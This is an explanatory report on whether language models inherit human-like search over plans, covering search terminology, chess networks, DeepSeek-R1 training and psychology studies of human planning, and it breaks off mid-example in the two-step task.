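# Whether Language Models Inherit Human-Like Plan Search, and How to Measure It

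## What does it mean to search over plans?

Planning is mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value, according to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of the psychology by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026). Psychologists and computer scientists usually describe this as a search through possible futures. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, and some of that text records people working out what to do. This raises the question of whether the models also learned to search as people do. Most of the vocabulary needed to state that question exactly comes from computer science.

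### The vocabulary of search

A woman is walking from home to a railway station to catch the 8.15. A *state* is a situation she could be in, described here by which junction she has reached and at what time. An *action* is something she can do in one state that leads to another. At each junction, she can turn left, go straight on or turn right. Her *goal* is to be on the platform before 8.15, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions, such as right, straight, straight, left. A *search tree* has her starting state at the top, with a branch for each action leading to a node for the resulting state. The same branching repeats from every new node.

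She will not consider all of it. *Depth* is how many steps ahead she looks, and *breadth* is how many alternative first actions she considers. If she considers going straight and turning right, and follows each for two junctions, her search has a breadth of two and a depth of two. In a two-player game, one step, or *ply*, is one player's move.

Considering every possible plan quickly becomes impractical because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With $K$ options at each of $N$ steps, there are $K^N$ possible sequences. Three turns at each of four junctions give $3^4 = 81$ routes, which a person could work through by hand. Ten junctions give 59,049 routes, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The number grows faster in chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) puts the average position at roughly 30 legal moves, so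 looking four plies ahead means considering about 810,000 sequences. Even four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, which psychologists use in the laboratory, has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions, according to Kuperwajs and colleagues.

Any practical search therefore leaves most of the tree unexamined. *Pruning* means dropping a branch without examining everything beneath it. If the walker believes that a left turn at the first junction leads to a river with no bridge, dropping that option removes 27 routes and leaves 54. Dropping a turn at the last junction of a route removes only that route. Early pruning saves the most work, but mistakes there also do the most damage. If the town has just opened a footbridge, the best route may be among the 27 dropped, and the rest of the search will not recover it.

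To decide what to drop and what to follow, she needs some idea of how good a state is before she knows where it leads. A *heuristic value* is a quick estimate of this, made without looking further ahead, such as the straight-line distance to the station. The estimate can be wrong. The road straight on may bring her nearest to the station after one step, even though every route from there meets a level crossing that closes at 8.05. If she compares only the states one step ahead, she goes straight on, and her choice is *myopic*. It is still myopic if she pictures the closed barrier but that doesn't affect which way she turns.

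What she ought to do is let the later states count. Say the best route beneath "straight" gets her to the platform four minutes late, and the best route beneath "right" gets her there six minutes early. Passing those values up the tree, so that they affect the first choice, is *value backup*, and here it tells her to turn right. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the rule for the general case, where an action may have several possible outcomes:

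$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s)=R(s)+\max_a Q(s,a)$$

The value of an action $a$ in state $s$ is the average value of the states $s'$ it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities $P$. The value $V(s)$ of a state is its own reward $R(s)$ plus the value of the best action available in it. Where the search stops, it uses a heuristic value instead of $V$. In a two-player game, the opponent picks every other move, so at those nodes the search passes the lowest value up the tree instead of the highest.

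Search methods also differ in the order they visit the tree. Breadth-first search looks at all three first turns, then all nine two-turn routes, then all 27 three-turn routes. It finds the plan with the fewest steps first, but it has to keep many unfinished routes in memory. Depth-first search follows one route to its end, then backtracks to the last junction with an untried turn. That needs little memory, but it can spend a long time exploring routes that start with a bad turn.

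Best-first search extends whichever route currently looks most promising, wherever it is in the tree, so it can leave one route unfinished, work on another and come back. A heuristic determines which route looks most promising. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes heuristics as what turns plain depth-first or breadth-first enumeration into best-first search.

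### A good move does not need a search

After a month, the walker no longer thinks about any of this. She turns right at the first junction because turning right has worked before. She now has a *learned policy*, a direct mapping from situations to actions. An observer sees the same turn as on the first day and cannot tell whether search or habit produced it.

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the same contrast as model-based versus model-free. A model-based system simulates what its actions would lead to. This is slow, but it can find good actions even from states the system has never encountered. A model-free system relies on how the same or similar actions turned out before, which is fast but requires that past experience. The two systems behave differently when something changes. If the walker hears that the right-hand road is closed, she can find a new route by searching before she leaves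 the house, whereas if she followed habit she would walk to the barrier.

Ruoss and colleagues built a chess network that plays well without running a search program. They collected positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine that searches, score the legal moves in each. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use, to predict those scores. Their largest network scores each legal move and plays the highest. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but how strong it is remains open to dispute. Its rating against other chess programs was 2299, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has evaluated them at classical time controls. Still, memorised positions cannot explain the play, because nearly every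 new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Stockfish did the searching beforehand, and the network learned to approximate the results.

A network without a search program may still do something like search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that chooses moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the engine's tree search, so the network picked its move in a single forward pass, one run of the computation from input to output. They gave it puzzles that a weaker network fails, and replaced its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) on one square of the board with activations from a slightly altered position. When they did this in one of the later layers, on the square where the player's piece would land two plies after the move being chosen, the log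 odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious role, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

So the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and gives evidence that it considers more than one line of play. This is more than habit, but demonstrating plan search in the full sense would also require showing that the network evaluates where the alternatives lead and chooses by comparing those evaluations.

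A look-ahead mechanism also doesn't determine which move the network finally plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which Leela's middle layers arrive at the winning move and its last layers replace it, usually with a quieter one. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions. When the researchers pushed the network's activations away from its bias toward safe play, it gave the right answer in 71.7% of them. A network can evidently have both a look-ahead procedure and a set of habits that sometimes override it.

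### Language models, and three places for a search

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Given a prompt $x$ and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, $p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, largely from the internet, by adjusting its weights to make the actual next token more probable. They don't set it planning problems as such at this stage, so it learns about planning only because that helps it predict what people wrote.

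Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good replies, and on human ratings of its answers. For many recent models, they add reinforcement learning on outcomes, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. These models write a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer.

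DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a fairly pure case. For each question the model R1-Zero produced 16 attempts. Each attempt $i$ earned a reward $r_i$ for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, and training then used its standing within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. The model's average score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer and began to include checks, reconsideration and alternative approaches. The developers deliberately left out human demonstrations of reasoning at this stage because they hypothesized that these might keep the model from finding better ways to reason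 that are not human-like. But R1-Zero started from a model already trained on ordinary text, so it was not free of human influence.

If a system built on such a model searches over plans, the search could happen in different places. *Internal search* would take place in the activations while the model computes its next tokens, and the reader would see only the result. *Written search* takes place in the trace, where the model writes down an option, follows it, judges it and turns to another. *External search* takes place in a separate program that calls the model. Tree of Thoughts is a well-known example. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes the program as keeping the list of partial solutions and deciding which to extend, while the model only proposes next steps and perhaps estimates how promising they are.

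Sharon calls an ordinary chain of thought linear, because the model commits to each step once it has written it. That is a fair description of simple step-by-step prompting. It fits R1-Zero's traces less well, since they go back and reconsider. A trace is a single line of text, but a line of text can record a tree, just as a depth-first search visits a branching tree in one continuous order. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model to do precisely this for board games, writing out trees up to three levels deep with up to five moves considered at each point. In one chess example the model's immediate evaluation favoured a move that does not win, and the written tree led it to the only one that does. (They call the method "internal search", since no outside program takes part. The tree is in the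 text, so by the distinction above it is written search.)

The question of whether models inherit human-like search applies to internal and written search. In an external search, the programmer sets the order of exploration and the pruning rules, so any likeness to human search comes mostly from the programmer's choices.

### Which level the question belongs to

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to solve the problem, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the levels with birds: aerodynamics sets the problem of flight, species solve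 it with different patterns of flapping and soaring, and muscles, bones and feathers carry out those patterns. For the walker, the problem is to reach the platform in time, the algorithm might be a best-first search with early pruning, and the implementation is her brain.

Language models are hard to analyze at the computational level because their developers first trained them to predict text. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Similarly, a model might offer a plan because the plan works, or because people usually write that sort of plan.

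Whether a language model searches like a human is a question at the algorithmic level, because brains and computer chips differ as hardware and two systems can solve the same problem in different ways. Ku and colleagues point out, though, that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Algorithms are also hard to observe. Kuperwajs and colleagues call human planning inherently unobservable, which is why psychologists mostly infer it by fitting models to people's choices. With a language model, researchers can at least inspect the network's internals if they have its weights.

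### Three separate claims

People who say that a model "can plan" may mean different things. Some may mean that its plans reach the goal. That is a claim about results, and the searchless chess networks show how good results can be when no search program is running.

When people say a system plans, they may mean that it searches: it generates possible sequences of actions, evaluates where they lead, and uses the evaluations to choose. A system can do that and still plan badly if its search is too shallow or its heuristic values are poor.

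The claim that a model searches *as people do* is still more demanding. Its search would need to have a similar depth and breadth, prune similar branches, and use the values it finds in a similar way when choosing. Chess engines search without meeting this standard. Schultz and colleagues note that traditional engines consider up to millions of positions per decision, and regard between 100 and 1,000 as comparable to human players. A model's search could also be partly human-like, for example similar in breadth but not in depth. Even a close likeness wouldn't show where the procedure came from. The model may have learned it from human-produced data (inheritance), or similar problems or constraints may have led people and models to similar procedures independently (convergence).

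If a model searches over plans the way people do, findings about human planning may help predict its behavior. For example, people tend to drop branches that look unpromising early on. A model that prunes the same way should overlook plans that begin with a loss but lead to a better outcome later, so testers would know where to look for failures. If the model searches differently, the prediction may fail without warning, because the two search procedures can give the same results on every ordinary problem and different results on an unusual one.

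The other question is whether a written deliberation explains the decision that follows it. A trace that compares three options and settles on the second explains the choice only if the comparison caused it. Readers will naturally assume that it did, as it might in their own case. But the network may have settled on the second option before writing anything, or it may write out a wide tree and then choose by the first step alone. A human tone doesn't help distinguish these cases. DeepSeek-AI trained the released version of R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-style thinking before its reinforcement learning began, partly because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a later reward for keeping the trace in one language made it more readable but made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

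## How do people search over plans?

The most detailed account of how people search over plans comes from four-in-a-row, a game played on a 4 × 9 board. Two players take turns placing pieces on empty squares, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) wrote a program meant to play this game as people do, mistakes included, and fitted it to individual players' moves (*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*). Other experiments use smaller problems to isolate one part of the search, such as when people abandon a branch or how much they will pay to look further.

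### A program that plays like a person

The program starts from a heuristic value for any board. It uses five features: how close the pieces are to the centre, two adjacent pieces with room to become four, two separated pieces on an otherwise empty line of four, three pieces on a line of four with the last square empty, and a completed four. Each feature has a weight, and the value of a board $s$ is the player's weighted total minus the opponent's:

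$$V(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\phi_i(s,\text{self})-\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\phi_i(s,\text{opponent})$$

Here $\phi_i$ measures how much of feature $i$ each side has, and $w_i$ is the feature's weight. Another constant scales the patterns of the player about to move, because that player can win immediately from three in a row, while the other player's three can still be blocked.

The program refines this value by searching. On each turn it does the following:

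1. With some probability it skips everything below and moves at random.
2. It drops some features at random. If it drops a particular three-in-a-row, it ignores that pattern everywhere in the tree until the next turn.
3. It finds the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and goes to the position at the end of it.
4. It adds every legal move from that position and computes the value of each resulting board, plus some random noise. It then prunes any move that falls short of the best one by more than a threshold.
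5. It passes the new values up the tree.
6. It stops with a fixed probability, or as soon as the result of the game is certain. Otherwise it returns to step 3. When it stops, it plays the first move with the highest value.

Suppose a program using best-first search is considering two moves for Black, valued at 2.3 and 1.8. It examines White's three possible replies to the first move and finds that they lead to positions worth 5.2, 4.8 and 0.3 to Black. White would pick the last, so the first move's value drops to 0.3 and the program switches to examining the second. This method searches some branches much more deeply than others.

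The program adds noise and drops features so that it makes human mistakes. Like people, it can throw away a winning move, because it prunes before it checks whether anyone has won and may have dropped the four-in-a-row that the move completes.

The program has ten adjustable parameters. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated them separately for each of 40 people who had played one another without a time limit. They repeatedly set aside a fifth of a person's moves, fitted the program to the rest, and used it to predict the moves they had set aside. The program predicted 40.8% of these moves exactly, far better than random guessing on a board with 36 squares. In another experiment, 30 people who knew the game watched short clips of play and judged whether people or the program had produced them. They were right 55.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

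The researchers also tried 22 other versions of the model, including some with a component removed. They concluded that predicting human moves requires a feature-based value, a tree search and some way of overlooking things. They did not list pruning, which they had included because earlier experiments, described below, had found that people prune. The four-in-a-row results are therefore better evidence that people search than that they prune.

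### Depth grows with practice

Van Opheusden and colleagues define a player's depth as the length of the best line of play in the fitted program's tree. By that measure, people look about 4 to 6 plies ahead. Thirty people played against computer opponents over five sessions, and their depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply in all. They also overlooked fewer features. Their rating went up by 90 points. In the fitted program, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and better attention for 46. Their feature weights got slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points. They played faster in the later sessions, so longer thinking time doesn't explain the added depth.

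The researchers found the same rise in depth and attention among 1,000 users of a phone version, who had each played at least 100 games in their own time. These users also improved their feature weights, which had started out worse than the laboratory players'.

The figure of 4 to 6 plies should be treated with more caution than the finding that depth grows with expertise. It is higher than players themselves report and higher than earlier studies had found. Noise adds up along each branch of the program's tree, so only the first few moves form a concrete plan, and the later ones are a rough sketch. The program also stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its decision has settled, whereas people stop more sensibly. Adding a rule that ends the search once the decision is unlikely to change lowered the estimated depth, but the players' choices could not be used to determine how strict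 the rule should be. Depth still grew with expertise under a range of settings. Comparing a language model's depth with the human figure would therefore require measuring both with the same program and stopping rule.

Searching deeper doesn't guarantee better play, either. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their fitted depth rose with the time limit, as expected if fitted depth measures how much a player computes, but they played no better. According to the fitted program, players with more time also overlooked more features, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra search.

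### The argument about chess

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether strong chess players search more deeply or recognise more at a glance. Kuperwajs and colleagues trace the argument to Adriaan de Groot, who in 1946 asked players to narrate their thoughts while choosing a move and found no differences between the reports of stronger and weaker players. De Groot then had players memorise a position and rebuild it, and the stronger players placed more pieces correctly. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions, many of them illegal. Players rebuilt the real positions better than the scrambled ones, which suggested that people store a chess position as small familiar patterns, or *chunks*. On this view, an expert mostly has better heuristic values and doesn't need a bigger search tree.

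Later experiments gave mixed results. Some researchers tried to disrupt search while leaving pattern recognition intact, by making people play under time pressure or while counting backwards. This hurt experts more than novices, as one would expect if experts depend on search. Studies that directly compared how experts and novices search have found differences in some cases but not in others. One compromise is that novices become experts by searching better, and experts then become grandmasters through pattern recognition. Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a theory of human chess planning that specifies the process.

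The four-in-a-row study offers a way to connect the two explanations. Nineteen people who had taken part in the five-session experiment and 19 newcomers each saw 96 positions for ten seconds at a time and rebuilt them from memory. The experienced players were better specifically at rebuilding the features that the program uses to evaluate a board. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that people who perceive these features more sharply can evaluate more positions per second, and so search deeper. If they are right, pattern recognition is part of what makes deep search possible.

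Deeper search may not fully explain expertise in chess. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, call the study by van Opheusden and colleagues a contribution to the debate and point out that it used a relatively simple game. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect that experts in chess or Go also learn better features, since many useful features in those games are far from obvious. So there is no agreed human profile for chess to compare a model with.

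### Newcomers barely look ahead

The people in these studies had played the game many times, or were about to. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead studied how people reason about games that were new to them. They devised 121 two-player games, almost all unfamiliar to the participants, in which players place pieces on a grid. The games differed in board size, number of moves per turn and what counts as winning. Over 1,000 people took part across several experiments.

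Their "Intuitive Gamer" model looks only one step ahead when choosing a move, which this report calls a myopic choice. It scores each possible next board by how far the move advances the player's own goal and how much it obstructs the opponent's, then picks a move at random, with better-scoring moves more likely. The researchers compared it with an "Expert Gamer", which is modeled on the four-in-a-row program, looks about five plies ahead and has a more sophisticated value function.

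In the main test, 302 people played 40 of the new games, plus tic-tac-toe, against one another, once each. Across 9,892 moves, the one-step model gave people's actual choices a higher probability than either the deep model or random play did. For 243 of the 302 players, it accounted for more than half of their moves. However, the deep model differs from the one-step model in both depth and values, so this comparison doesn't show that depth alone makes the difference.

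A separate experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of search depth. From the rules and a picture of the empty board, 238 people judged how likely each game was to end in a draw and how likely the first player was to win. The model makes these judgments by playing a few imaginary games against itself and using the results. Its predictions explained 81% of the variation in people's average judgments, about as much as any model could given how noisy the judgments were. The deep model explained 65% and random play 47%. Here Collins and colleagues also changed one component at a time, and making the search deeper worsened the fit. The model best matched how much people disagreed with one another when it played about 5 to 7 imaginary games per person.

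The one-step model fit less well, and other models did comparatively better, in tic-tac-toe, which everyone already knew, and in games where completing a line *loses*. Late in a game, versions that look further ahead predicted moves about as well as the one-step model, perhaps because having fewer legal moves makes it easier to think deeply. Even the new games belong to a familiar genre, so it is unknown whether people would search as shallowly in a truly unfamiliar task.

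This seems to conflict with the four-in-a-row results. Players of that game already had a fitted depth of around 5 in their first session, and five sessions added only one ply, so the usual rate of improvement cannot explain a jump from 1 to 5. The first session did include half an hour of games, and people may change quickly at the very start. But some of the gap probably comes from the measure, since random stopping inflates the depth of the four-in-a-row program. Finding out would require fitting the same model to the same people from their very first move through to expertise, which no one has yet done.

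### A large loss can end the search

The best evidence for pruning comes from a task in Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. The task had only six states, shown as boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. Participants learned the layout, then planned sequences of 2 to 8 moves to earn as much as possible. On half the trials, they had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any of the moves carried out.

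A few moves carried a large loss, which was 140 for one group of participants, 100 for another and 70 for the rest. Suppose someone starts in box 3 with three moves to make. One route takes the large loss, then loses another 20, then gains 140. The best route without a large loss ends at −20. When the large loss is 140, the route through it also ends at −20, and people in that group reliably avoided the loss. When the large loss is 70, the route through it earns $-70-20+140=50$, so avoiding it leaves someone 70 worse off.

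Huys and colleagues modelled pruning as a chance $\gamma$ that the search stops after a step and counts everything beyond it as zero:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+(1-\gamma)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

$R(s,a)$ is what the move itself wins or loses, and $s'$ is the box it leads to. In the model, $\gamma$ takes one value, $\gamma_S$, after a large loss and another, $\gamma_G$, after any other move. In the example, someone who stops only after large losses would value the losing first move at $-70+(1-\gamma_S)\times 120$. If $\gamma_S$ is above about 0.58, this value is below −20, and the better route looks worse than the other.

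People in the 70 group usually took the loss in this short problem. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain. A model that always searches to the end predicted 77% of all choices. Separating the two values of $\gamma$ improved the fit further, even after a penalty for the extra complexity, and the final model predicted 91%. Pruning after losses was also distinct from weighing losses more heavily than equal gains.

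The final model also needed a component unrelated to search, because people had evidently learned to like box 1 and kept choosing it when it no longer made sense. Moving from box 6 to box 1 loses 20 but opens the way to the gain of 140, and people made that move 90% of the time when they had enough moves left to collect the gain. On their last move, they still chose it about 40% of the time, even though it could only lose 20 and the other button would have won 20.

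There is also no sign that people pruned less when pruning hurt their results more, since giving each group its own parameters did not improve the model. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex, comparable to an animal freezing when it expects something bad. They found that people with more symptoms of low mood, within the normal range, pruned more.

In the six-box task, people stop exploring a plan when they reach a large immediate loss, regardless of what might follow. The four-in-a-row program instead drops a move when its estimated value is well below that of the best alternative. A language model could follow either rule without the other, so the claim that it "prunes as people do" would mean something different in each case.

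### Paying for each look

If every step of thinking takes effort, pruning and stopping early may be sensible. To study this, researchers needed to see the individual steps of planning, which *Mouselab-MDP* turns into mouse clicks. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* describes how participants see a branching map with hidden rewards and click on a location to reveal its reward. When they have seen enough, they choose a path with the arrow keys. They are charged for each click, so they have to decide which branch to inspect, how far down to go and when to stop.

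The value of a single click is how much it should improve the final choice, minus its cost $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a V_{\text{after}}(a)\big]-\max_a V_{\text{now}}(a)-c$$

Suppose one path is worth 5 for certain, and another is worth either 10 or −10 with equal probability. Without more information, the safe path is the best choice. If a click reveals the other path's value, the participant can take 10 half the time and 5 the other half, for an average of 7.5, so the click is worth making if it costs less than 2.5. If the safe path were worth 12, nothing the click could reveal would change the decision, so a click at any cost would be wasted. A fully optimal planner would also consider what later clicks could add, because a click may be useless alone but valuable as the first of several.

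Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources*, compared people's clicks with the optimal strategy and with a range of simpler rules. People adapted their strategy to the problem, and no single simple rule matched their behavior. Overall, they resembled the optimal planner but differed from it in systematic ways, which the researchers think may come from mental limits they have not yet identified.

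It is hard to reconcile people's ability to adapt their planning with pruning that persists even when it leads to worse results. But the tasks differ in how much they rely on memory. Mouselab shows the map on the screen, whereas Huys's participants had to remember the rewards and work through the tree in their heads. A reflex that cuts the search short may matter more when the tree is hard to hold in mind, though neither experiment tests this.

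Studies that don't use Mouselab also suggest that people ration their thinking. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of millions of online chess games that used the Stockfish engine to estimate how much a deeper search would improve the move chosen in each position. Players spent longer on positions where a deeper search would help more, and this tendency was greater in stronger players. In another task, people traced a path through disks scrolling down a touchscreen, with larger disks worth more. They coped with the task's demands by looking less far ahead or updating their plan less often, while keeping their calculations precise.

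People may also differ in how much effort planning takes them. In a doctoral dissertation using Mouselab, Felso extended the optimal model with personal penalties, including one for looking further into the future. Someone who stops early may look careless by a common standard but be planning sensibly given how much effort it takes them. This makes it harder to say which stopping point is human-like.

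### Planning without the whole tree

All of these accounts take the search tree as given, but people may plan on a simplified version of the problem. The usual assumption, as Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, describe it, is that people represent a task completely and then use heuristics to plan within that representation. They argue that people also control the representation itself. A planner does best with the version $c$ that gives the highest value of

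$$U(\text{plan made using } c)-C(c),$$

where $U$ is how well the resulting plan would work in the real situation and $C$ is how complicated the version is to use.

The woman walking to the station could picture every side street, parked van and traffic light. But if only the bridge and the level crossing affect her route, she can plan just as well with those two. Leaving out the side streets differs from pruning, which drops branches from a tree she has begun to build, because their branches never appear in the tree at all. It therefore leads to different mistakes. If she has left out an alley, she won't consider it however long she thinks.

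*Subgoals* break a large problem into smaller ones. If the walker faces twenty junctions and first decides to reach the market square after ten, she can plan each half separately, which leaves $2\times 3^{10}=118{,}098$ routes to consider instead of about 3.5 billion. She may miss the best route if it doesn't pass through the square. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, people in a task like the six-box one both pruned and broke the task into a hierarchy of subtasks. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* cites work in which people stored and reused sequences of actions, which avoids planning the same stretch twice.

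It is even possible to respond to distant consequences without simulating the steps in between. The *successor representation* stores, for each state $s$, how often the planner can expect to visit every other state $s'$ afterwards, usually giving less weight to later visits. Writing that prediction as $M(s,s')$, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

Suppose the walker hears that a friend is waiting outside the library. She raises $R$ for that corner and can immediately use her stored predictions to work out which junctions now have a higher value. If she were walking purely from habit, she would need many walks to adjust. But if a road closes, her predictions about where each turn leads are out of date, and she has to relearn them or start simulating. An experimenter who changes only the rewards may therefore mistake stored predictions for search, so changing the connections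 between states is a better test.

Kuperwajs and colleagues see single-step simulation and the successor representation as two ends of a range, with subgoals between them. People may also mix methods in one decision. In *plan-until-habit*, a person simulates a few steps and then uses habitual values for the rest. This scheme reproduces several findings from planning experiments, including shallower search under time pressure.

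### How researchers observe a search

None of these studies measures the search directly. De Groot's method of having people think aloud comes closest to asking them what they considered. In *Studying Human Planning with the “Think-Aloud” Method*, Li, Lin and Ma applied it to four-in-a-row, asking participants to say everything that went through their minds as they played. The game suits this method because the same laboratory's program already estimates each player's search depth from their moves, so researchers can compare what players say with what their moves imply.

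People can describe only the slower parts of their planning aloud. Kuperwajs and colleagues report brain recordings in which simulated steps follow each other every 40 to 200 milliseconds, too fast to describe one by one. Other recordings show a slower process, at about 800 milliseconds per state, which is probably closer to what people experience as planning. It is not known whether the two processes have different functions. Someone who mentions two moves while thinking aloud may have considered ten, and having to talk may change how a person plans. De Groot's think-aloud reports also did not distinguish strong players from weak ones, which could mean that both searched alike or that the reports missed the difference.

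Researchers can measure response times and eye movements without asking people to describe anything. In four-in-a-row, the size of the fitted program's search predicted how long people took, but the average correlation was 0.35, which leaves most of the variation in thinking time unexplained. The squares the program visited while searching correlated at 0.54 with the squares ten participants looked at. Both results support the program, since neither kind of data went into fitting it. But people also pause because they are tired or unsure, and they can look at a square without imagining a move there.

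Clicks show the exact order in which someone gathered information, but using them to study planning assumes that people look things up on a screen in much the same way as they recall or imagine them. Mouselab also draws the tree and keeps showing what each click revealed, so it provides little evidence about how people construct a tree or what they forget.

Fitting a model requires only a record of choices, so the method is easy to apply to large numbers of players and, in principle, to language models. However, it can only find a process that the researcher has thought to include. In four-in-a-row, a player who learns to value a pattern missing from the program might appear to be searching deeper. Van Opheusden and colleagues checked that the fitting procedure doesn't confuse depth with the weights of features already in the program, and they found the same link between depth and expertise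 with other versions of the program. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out features nobody has thought of. The same problem affects the *two-step task*, a widely used test with two choices per trial, where a sophisticated habit can look like planning.

Kuperwajs and colleagues list as an open question whether the patterns found in board games hold for other kinds of planning. The table below therefore gives the range of each signature and the evidence for it.

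| Signature | Evidence in people | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Depth rises with skill | Fitted depth rose by about one ply over five sessions, and also rose among 1,000 phone players (van Opheusden and colleagues) | Four-in-a-row. Disputed in chess. First-time players of new games look about one step ahead (Collins and colleagues) |
| Selective pruning | People stop searching after a large loss, even when this costs them money (Huys and colleagues) | Clearest in the six-box task. The four-in-a-row program uses a different pruning rule, and the evidence for it is weaker |
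| Sensitivity to the cost of thinking | People adapt which rewards they reveal, broadly as an optimal planner would (Callaway and colleagues). Chess players think longer where it helps more (Kuperwajs and colleagues) | Mouselab, online chess and the touchscreen task. Pruning after losses did not weaken as it became more costly |
| Simplification | People plan on a reduced version of the problem (Ho and colleagues) | Only problems with details that a planner can safely leave out |
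| Subgoals | People divide a task into subtasks and reuse sequences of actions | Only problems that divide into parts. The four-in-a-row program predicts moves without subgoals |
| Characteristic errors | Players overlook patterns on the board. People avoid a loss with a larger gain behind it, or move to a box they have learned to like when it can no longer pay | Each error is specific to its task. Overlooked patterns become rarer with practice |
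| Individual variation | Players differ in fitted depth and attention. Pruning varies with mood, and the cost of planning varies between people (Felso) | Four-in-a-row, the six-box task and Mouselab, though each measures a different quantity |

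## What can task success and matching choices show?

The easiest thing to measure about a planner is whether its plans work. Most of the argument over whether language models can plan has been about how often their plans work.

### Can language models plan?

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave models standard problems from automated planning, such as rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4, the best model they tried, produced a working plan about 12% of the time. It did worse when they replaced the names of objects and actions with unrelated words, a change that makes no difference to a program that searches. Kambhampati has argued that such models retrieve plausible plans from their training data, and that a separate program should check those plans.

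GPT-4's result is now mainly of historical interest. It predates reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so it is not enough to determine what current systems can do.

A low score doesn't identify an algorithm either. If a system always found the right 20-step plan but had a 10% chance of garbling each step as it wrote it down, its plans would work $0.9^{20}\approx 12\%$ of the time. GPT-4's score is therefore compatible with perfect search and errors in writing out the plan, though there is no reason to think that this is what happened. The renaming test is more informative than the score because it changes only the names, which a searcher could ignore. But a system that searched would also do worse after renaming if it relied on familiar words to judge how good a state is.

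High scores are just as ambiguous, since the searchless chess networks achieved them too. A model could do well in a new game by searching, by recognising similarities to games it has read about, or by trying things and remembering what worked.

### The two-step task

Choices are more informative on problems where different algorithms would choose differently. The best-known example is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues used in 2011 to separate planning from habit. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version. A player picks one of two rockets. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens, who gives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

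Suppose the left rocket usually goes to the red planet and the right rocket to the blue one. Each planet is currently worth 0.5, meaning that its better alien pays out half the time. The player takes the left rocket, lands on the blue planet, which is the rare outcome, and gets treasure. The value of the blue planet rises to 0.6. A planner works out what each rocket is now worth:

$$Q(\text{left})=0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.6=0.53$$
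$$Q(\text{right})=0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.6=0.57$$

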